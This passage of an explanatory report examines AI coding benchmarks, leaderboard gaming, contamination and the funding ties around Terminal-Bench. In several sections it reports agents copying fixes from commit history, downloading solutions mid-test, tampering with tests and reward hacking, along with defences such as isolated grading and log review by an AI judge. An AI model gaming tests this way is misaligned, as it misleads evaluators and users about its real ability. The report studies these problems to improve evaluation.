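Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, had already dropped Pro from its coding index in June. The Decoder reports that some models had copied the fix from the project's commit history, the record of past changes stored with the code. A model can do this even with a task it never saw in training, so using new issues does not prevent it. When Epoch AI runs SWE-bench Verified, it deletes the later commit history and cuts off network access.

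Artificial Analysis replaced Pro with another benchmark, DeepSWE. Luu objects in *Exercises in benchmarking and evals, part 7* that DeepSWE's 113 tasks give little information about which model suits a particular programmer, since hardly any resemble Luu's own work. The current index uses neither benchmark, according to Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology*.

OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write tasks specifically for testing models. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) presents 100 such tasks and keeps 76 of them private, along with their environments and graders. Before release, the graders for nearly half the tasks also had to distinguish alternative solutions from lazy and deceptive ones. This design avoids several of SWE-bench's faults. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 67.3%, but Pigott chose tasks that were difficult for current models, so the scores probably understate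 how well models would do on ordinary requests.

### Gaming a leaderboard that has fresh questions

Chatbot Arena, the leaderboard run by the company that Laude Ventures backed, has no fixed set of questions for models to memorise. Users type their own questions, then vote on answers from two anonymous models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) showed that companies could still gain an advantage, because Arena let some developers test several versions of a model privately and publish the score of only one. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

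Suppose a company enters 27 equally good versions and chance typically moves each rating by 10 points. On average, the best rating would be about 20 points too high, whereas the rating of a company that entered only one version would not be inflated.

Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the data from Arena's votes, while 83 open-weight models together had received 30%. Developers can use this data to train models to give the kinds of answers Arena's users prefer.

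Arena's operators replied that they had disclosed private testing and that all developers could use it. They also argued that a company that tests more versions may find one that really is better, and they disputed the paper's figures on open models. The argument about better versions is valid but incomplete. New votes after release should reduce the effect of luck on the winner's rating, but readers cannot judge how much of that effect remains unless they know how many versions the company tested. Both sides had a stake in the dispute, as several of the paper's researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

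Publishing every result, including those for withdrawn versions, would have prevented this kind of leaderboard gaming. Konwinski's remedy for contamination would not have prevented it, because Arena's questions were already fresh.

### Scores that companies choose to publish

Companies can be just as selective in their own announcements. Baack and colleagues counted 231 benchmarks that companies highlighted in 139 model releases. Of these, 63.2%, or about 146, appeared in only one company's releases, so a buyer has no rival's score to compare on them.

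Some of the benchmarks are also private to the company. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5, which gave a score of 73.1% on an internal coding benchmark, against 68.5% for the previous model. OpenAI did not describe the tasks or give results for other companies' models. Keeping a test private protects it from contamination but also stops outsiders from finding the kinds of faults that OpenAI found in Verified and Pro.

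Lab-reported scores on public benchmarks also depend on the harness. The Center for AI Safety found that GPT models scored higher on Pro in OpenAI's own Codex software than in a plain command-line harness. The gap was 25% for GPT-5 and 4% for GPT-5.4.

In *Language Model Developers Should Report Train-Test Overlap* (2024), Zhang and colleagues found that developers had published information about overlap between training data and tests for only 9 of 30 models. Developers have since begun to add warnings. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI attached a note about "evidence of memorization" to GPT-5.5's score on Pro, and that Anthropic reported signs of memorisation on three versions of SWE-bench when it released Claude Opus 4.7. Ganhotra wants companies to publish a second score on the cleaner tasks, along with the findings for each task. OpenAI did not release those findings after either audit.

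Accurate scores can still be a poor guide to how well a model does useful work. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 on tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. The two models roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks, but Claude scored 17 points higher on the real tasks. The index may reward skills that Epoch's work does not require, so contamination is not necessarily the reason for the difference. Epoch's tasks are also a narrow sample, and another organisation might find a different gap.

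### Open weights and open training data

Konwinski required open weights for the K Prize, but weights alone do not show whether a model is contaminated, because they contain no list of the documents it was trained on. Researchers can use the weights to measure how likely the model is to produce the exact text of an accepted fix. A high probability may mean that the model memorised the fix, or only that the fix is the obvious one. The model may also have learned what to change without learning the wording, so a low probability does not rule out contamination.

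The developers of StarCoder, an open-weight coding model, published its training data, so other researchers can search it directly for SWE-bench tasks. Prathifkumar and colleagues report that Zhou and colleagues used software to search the data and had experts check the matches. Zhou's group found 10.6% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 8.7% of those in the full benchmark.

Researchers can also use open data to estimate how much exposure affects scores. Ganhotra cites work by Riddell, Ni and Cohan on two older coding benchmarks, where models did 32% to 62.5% better on the questions most similar to their training data than on the least similar. Some of this difference may be because common kinds of questions are easier.

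A search of the training data can miss a reworded or translated answer, and it works only if the developer publishes the data from every stage of training. Few developers publish any. Of the nine models for which Zhang and colleagues found information, four had open training data, and for the other five the public had to rely on the developers' own statistics. The leading closed labs do not release their training data, so outsiders who want to rule out contamination in those models have to use tasks written after training ended.

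## Do the benchmarks that the Institute builds and funds avoid the same problems?

Terminal-Bench, the best-known benchmark the Laude Institute has helped build, is open to the same objection Konwinski raised against SWE-bench, because its tasks and solutions are public. Its makers repair and replace tasks and check submissions for cheating, but these measures cannot show whether a model was trained on the answers. Some other benchmarks the Institute funds either have private tasks or have no answers to leak, but each of these designs has a drawback.

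### What Slingshots pays for

The Institute funds benchmarks through Slingshots, its programme of fast grants for computer science researchers. Recipients can get money, computing power, engineering help and advice. According to Laude Institute's *Introducing Slingshots // ONE* (2025), the one condition is that they ship the work "through an open-source project, startup, or other artifact". By the second batch, the condition had narrowed to shipping the work as open source, according to Laude Institute's *Announcing Slingshots // TWO* (2026).

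Six of the 15 projects in the first batch, announced in November 2025, were benchmarks: Terminal-Bench, CodeClash, ARC-AGI-3, a Stanford test of unsolved questions, Formula Code (making real software run faster) and BizBench (office work). Neither version of the condition requires protection against contamination. The open-source rule may discourage such protection, since the simplest way to open-source a benchmark is to publish all its tasks.

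### How a Terminal-Bench task works

Stanford researchers and the Institute launched Terminal-Bench in May 2025 to test agents that work by typing commands into a computer. Each task has an instruction, a Docker container holding the files the agent needs, a set of tests, and a reference solution that a person has checked.

Suppose a task asks for a web server that publishes any page a user uploads. The agent would install the software, configure it and try it out. When the agent stopped, the tests would upload a page and check that the server returned it, so any method that produced a working server would pass.

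Harbor, a framework released with version 2.0, runs this process. It starts a container for each task, gives the agent the instruction and runs the tests at the end. Users first run the reference solutions to check that the setup works. Since version 3.0, Harbor has copied the agent's finished files to a separate container and run the tests there. This makes it harder for an agent to pass by tampering with the tests, and lets operators regrade old work after they correct a test.

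Volunteers propose Terminal-Bench tasks, which then go through automated checks and review by several people. For each task, the team also runs the reference solution, a strong agent, and an agent that tries to cheat.

The score is the share of attempts that pass. On version 4.0, each agent makes five attempts at each of 66 tasks, so Claude Opus 5.5's 64.8% means it passed 214 of 330. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, a guide from a data company that helps fund the benchmark, gives a margin of 3.1 points for that score, but this covers only the variation between repeated runs. The margin could be as large as 11 points when the score is used to estimate how the agent would do on terminal work in general, because 66 tasks are a small sample.

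### Scores and versions

In June 2025 an agent from the company Warp led the original benchmark with 52%, nine points ahead of Claude Opus 4, as Terminal-Bench (2025) announced. The team has since replaced the tasks twice, and the leading scores have fallen and risen again:

| Version | Released | Tasks | Leading score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | May 2025 | 80 | 52% (Warp, June 2025) |
| 2.1 | May 2026 | 89 | 87.4% (GPT-6 Astra) |
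| 3.0 | July 2026 | 74 | 42.7% (Claude Opus 5) |
| 4.0 | August 2026 | 66 | 64.8% (Claude Opus 5.5) |

Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* lists Copilot Fusion first on version 4.1 with 71.2%, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, both at 65.8%. A model's score on the same version can differ between sources. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, has 60.9% on version 4.0 in Snorkel AI's listing but 67.2% in Artificial Analysis' results.

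Scores on different versions of Terminal-Bench are not comparable, even when the tasks are nearly the same. Claude Opus 5 rose from 42.7% on version 3.0 to 53.9% on 4.0, which contains no new tasks. The team had removed eight tasks, fixed 19 and given agents a flat limit of eight hours. GPT-5.6 Sol was half a point ahead of Claude Fable 5 on 3.0 and seven points behind it on 4.0. The team now numbers versions to show how changes affect earlier results: a new first digit means every agent must be run again, a new second digit means old work must be regraded, and a new third digit means results are unchanged.

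Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, released in August 2026, applies the same format to scientific research. In one of its 70 tasks, the agent uses satellite data to classify 40 lakes on the Greenland ice sheet by how they drain. Scientists submitted 920 proposals, and fewer than one in 13 became tasks. At launch, each model attempted every task three times. The Terminal-Bench team reported that Claude Opus 5 scored highest, passing 63 of its 210 attempts (30.0%).

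GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, soon passed that record with 68.1%, and Claude Opus 5.5 has 63.3%, according to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench-Science*. Some of the jump may come from the reviewers calibrating the tasks to be hard for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) points out that picking questions which particular models fail gives any new model an artificial advantage. But this advantage cannot explain most of the jump, because Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash also came out in September and both scored below 15%.

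Contamination is also possible because contributors submit their tasks as public pull requests, which can put a task online well before the benchmark's release. The K Prize avoided this by freezing the models before collecting its test tasks. There is no evidence that GPT-6 Astra trained on the science tasks, but the benchmark's release date does not rule it out.

### Public tasks and public answers

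According to Epoch AI, 80 tasks from the first version were visible on the project's website and on GitHub, each with a script that solved it. Anyone can download version 2.0 and run its reference solutions. The team also built versions 3.0 and 4.0 in the open and distributes the tasks through Harbor's website. Training data taken from GitHub could therefore include both the tasks and their solutions.

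The main protection against contamination is a "canary string", an unusual run of characters placed in the task files. Developers can search their training data for it and delete any file that contains it. This only works if developers cooperate, and it misses copies that lack the string, such as a blog post that explains how to solve a task.

Agents can also look up answers during the test, because Terminal-Bench gives them internet access. The team allows this access because it wants to measure agents with their full set of tools. Since version 3.0, it has relied on an instruction telling agents not to search for solutions, which it calls "surprisingly effective".

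Some entrants have cheated more directly. In a notice about version 2.0, the Terminal-Bench team reported that OpenBlock's agent had contained encrypted solutions and that QuantFlow had uploaded the tests along with its agent. The team removed both agents from the leaderboard. OpenBlock apologised publicly, while QuantFlow said it had included the tests by accident. A third agent, ForgeCode, had downloaded solutions from the internet in several trials, which the team rescored as zero. Entrants must now provide a log of every trial they pass, and an AI judge checks the logs for reward hacking, which means using a loophole to pass without showing the intended skill.

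A log shows what an agent did during the test, so it can reveal that the agent downloaded a solution. It is much less useful for detecting a memorised solution, because a model that learned the answer in training would type the same commands as a model that worked it out. The only sign of memorisation might be an odd remark, like the one GPT-5.2 made on SWE-bench Verified.

New tasks are a better defence. When version 3.0 replaced every task, Claude Fable 5's score dropped from 83.8% to 33.8%, but the drop is weak evidence about contamination because the team aimed to make the new tasks harder. Version 4.0 removed two tasks because their solutions were public, and added no new ones. There seems to be no published estimate of how much Terminal-Bench scores rise when a model has been exposed to the answers.

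Openness has been more useful for finding faulty tasks. In May 2026 Terminal-Bench (2026) announced fixes to 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. Nine had broken because something they relied on outside the container had changed, and eight gave agents too little time or computing power. Others had instructions that did not match the tests. One task specified a query for the database system PostgreSQL, but its tests required the dialect of another system, Spark.

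After the fixes, Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 58% to 70.1% in Anthropic's Claude Code harness, but the ranking of agents barely changed. *Benchmarks as Software*, a paper on the audit, compares 19 agents before and after the fixes and reports a rank correlation of 0.958, where 1 would mean an identical order. The choice of harness mattered more. Moving an OpenAI model from Codex to a plainer harness lowered its accuracy by up to 29.9 points, though a longer time limit closed the gap.

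A fault rate of 31% is worse than the 16% that OpenAI established for SWE-bench Verified, though OpenAI examined only part of that benchmark. The Terminal-Bench team published its findings task by task, which OpenAI did not do. Many of the fixes began with user reports, and the Chinese AI company Z.ai contributed to 11 of the fixes. Z.ai had an interest in the outcome because its models appear on the leaderboard, but its rivals can read every change.

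### The same format for testing and training

Harbor can train agents as well as test them. *Introducing Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harbor* (Merrill and Shaw, 2025) lists support for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks repeatedly and training strengthens the behaviour that earns a reward. A Terminal-Bench task already supplies the reward, because its tests pass or fail. A developer whose agent is bad at configuring servers can write a few hundred new server tasks, train on them and measure the improvement with the same software. University groups probably gain the most, since large labs can build such tools themselves. The second Slingshots batch includes an open project that trains terminal agents this way.

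The drawback is that the benchmark's tasks can be used for training as they are, so a developer could train on them by pointing the software at the wrong dataset. Even a developer who avoids them and trains only on close imitations will probably raise the score more than they improve the agent's ability at other work.

The plan for Terminal-Bench-Science is for scientists to contribute workflows and for "frontier labs" to "optimize against them", according to the Terminal-Bench site. This is Konwinski's idea of using benchmarks to steer the labs, and it makes sense if the tasks are a good sample of what scientists need.

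Faulty tests also do more harm in training, where a model can learn to exploit them habitually. Zhong, Segal and colleagues audited 1,968 tasks from five terminal benchmarks and found that models could exploit the tests in 16% of them (*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, 2026).

### Benchmarks that are harder to leak

In CodeClash, each model maintains a program, the programs compete, and the models revise their code between rounds. The best program depends on the opponents' programs, so there is no single solution to memorise, although a model's training data may still include good strategies for similar contests. However, the scores are relative. A model that wins 70% of its matches may be very good or may have had weak opponents, and its score can fall when a stronger rival joins, even if it programs as well as before.

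The Stanford project tests models on questions that nobody has answered. A correct answer cannot be in the training data if no one has written it down. But the evaluators have no answer to compare with the model's. Experts may need days to check a single response, and they may disagree. Answers to mathematical questions are easier to check if the model writes its proof in a form that software can verify. Each question can also be used only once, like the K Prize's issues. Frontier-CS, which the Institute funded in June 2026, is meant to avoid the grading problem. Laude Institute's *Announcing Slingshots // THREE* (2026) describes it as a set of computer science problems that are both unsolved and verifiable.

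ARC-AGI-3 keeps most of its tasks hidden. Each task is a simple video game without instructions, so the agent has to work out the rules and goal by playing. Stanford AIMS Lab's *ARC-AGI-3* counts 25 public games, 55 semi-private and 55 fully private. The ARC Prize Foundation publishes only overall scores for the 110 hidden games. Semi-private tasks can still leak when testers send them to a company's servers, a risk that *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) acknowledges for the previous version of the benchmark.

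Hiding the games did not keep the benchmark difficult for long. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% in the spring of 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on the semi-private games in the standard harness and 99.9% in a harness that let it reuse its earlier reasoning, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Memorisation is an unlikely explanation because the games were hidden, so this saturation is better evidence of real progress than the 87.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.1.

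It did not prevent a misleading comparison either. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, compared the 99.9% with 7.8% for the company's previous model, with a footnote about the harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that the older model had used the standard harness, so the fair comparison is between 62.7% and 7.8%.

Because ARC-AGI-3 keeps some of its games hidden, nobody outside the foundation can check whether one of them is broken or unfair. The public games are a poor substitute, since a prizewinner in the foundation's contest for open-source entries found that results on them did not reliably predict the leaderboard score (ARC Prize, 2026).

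### Who should see the questions?

Outsiders can find faults in a public test, as OpenAI did in SWE-bench Verified. Keeping the questions hidden prevents developers from training on them, but everyone else then has to trust whoever runs the test to write fair questions, guard them and treat all companies alike. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues warn that an organisation that runs a private benchmark and also sells access or advice could shape the test to suit its customers.

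Truong and colleagues propose keeping a benchmark's questions, answers and scoring rules private, while publishing what it is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so. They base this on the SAT, the American college admissions test, whose owner keeps the live questions secret but publishes specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. They think AI tests need even tighter secrecy, because a student forgets most questions while a company can record every one that a tester sends to its model.

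The weakness of this plan is that a public design document would not have revealed the worst faults in SWE-bench, which were in its content. Independent auditors with access to the questions could find such faults, and Truong and colleagues favour outside audits, but the public would then have to trust the auditors as well. Sanmi Koyejo, one of Truong's co-authors, also helps to lead Terminal-Bench-Science, where the content is public.

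Wohnig and colleagues suggest keeping questions secret only temporarily. In PeerBench, their prototype, contributors write new questions and publish a hash of each one, a short code computed from the question's text that changes if the text is altered. Models then answer the questions in identical sealed environments. After each round, the organisers retire some questions and may publish them. Anyone can then recompute the hashes to confirm that the models were given these questions. Retired questions never count towards a new score.

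This scheme answers the complaint about inspection better than permanent secrecy does, though readers find a broken question only after it has affected a ranking. It also needs a steady supply of good questions, and Terminal-Bench-Science's rejection rate suggests how much work that would take. A closed model could take part only if its maker handed over the weights. Wohnig and colleagues propose the scheme as an addition to open benchmarks, not a replacement.

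Terminal-Bench could use the same delay by publishing new tasks only after scoring the current models on them. The volunteers would then have to write and review those tasks in private, and the project would lose some of the openness that has helped it find its own mistakes.

### How independent is the Institute?

The Institute is closely involved in Terminal-Bench. Konwinski advised the project, co-authored the announcement of version 3.0 and belongs to the Harbor team. Alex Shaw, who helps lead both projects, is on the Institute's staff. The Institute is therefore praising its own work when it calls Terminal-Bench an industry standard. Braden Hancock, who runs Slingshots at the Institute, co-founded Snorkel AI, which also gives grants to the benchmark.

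AI companies are also involved. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sponsored version 3.0, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Z.ai and SpaceX AI helped pay for the leaderboard runs on 4.0. Ludwig Schmidt, a leader of Terminal-Bench-Science, is affiliated with both Stanford and Anthropic, according to Snorkel AI. Testing Claude Fable 5 on the 70 science tasks cost about $14,000, which helps explain why the project needs sponsors.

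These companies then use the results in their advertising. OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra cites three benchmarks that the Institute has funded: Terminal-Bench 4.0, Terminal-Bench-Science and ARC-AGI-3. The post also includes praise for the model from Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, who worked on ARC-AGI-3.

None of this shows that anyone has manipulated a result, and public tasks make manipulation harder to hide. OpenAI reported 57.9% for its own model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, close to the leaderboard's 58.2%, and its figures for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 were also within about two points of the leaderboard's. The gap was larger on Terminal-Bench-Science, where OpenAI reported 52.6% for Claude Fable 5.1 and the leaderboard lists 40.0%. The higher figure favors a competitor of OpenAI, and the difference probably comes from different settings.

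A sponsor would gain more from influencing the choice of tasks and limits than from a false score. The changes between versions 3.0 and 4.0 were reasonable and fully documented, but they moved an Anthropic model from just behind an OpenAI model to well ahead of it. Outsiders can examine each of those decisions, but the people making them do their work with money from the companies they rank.
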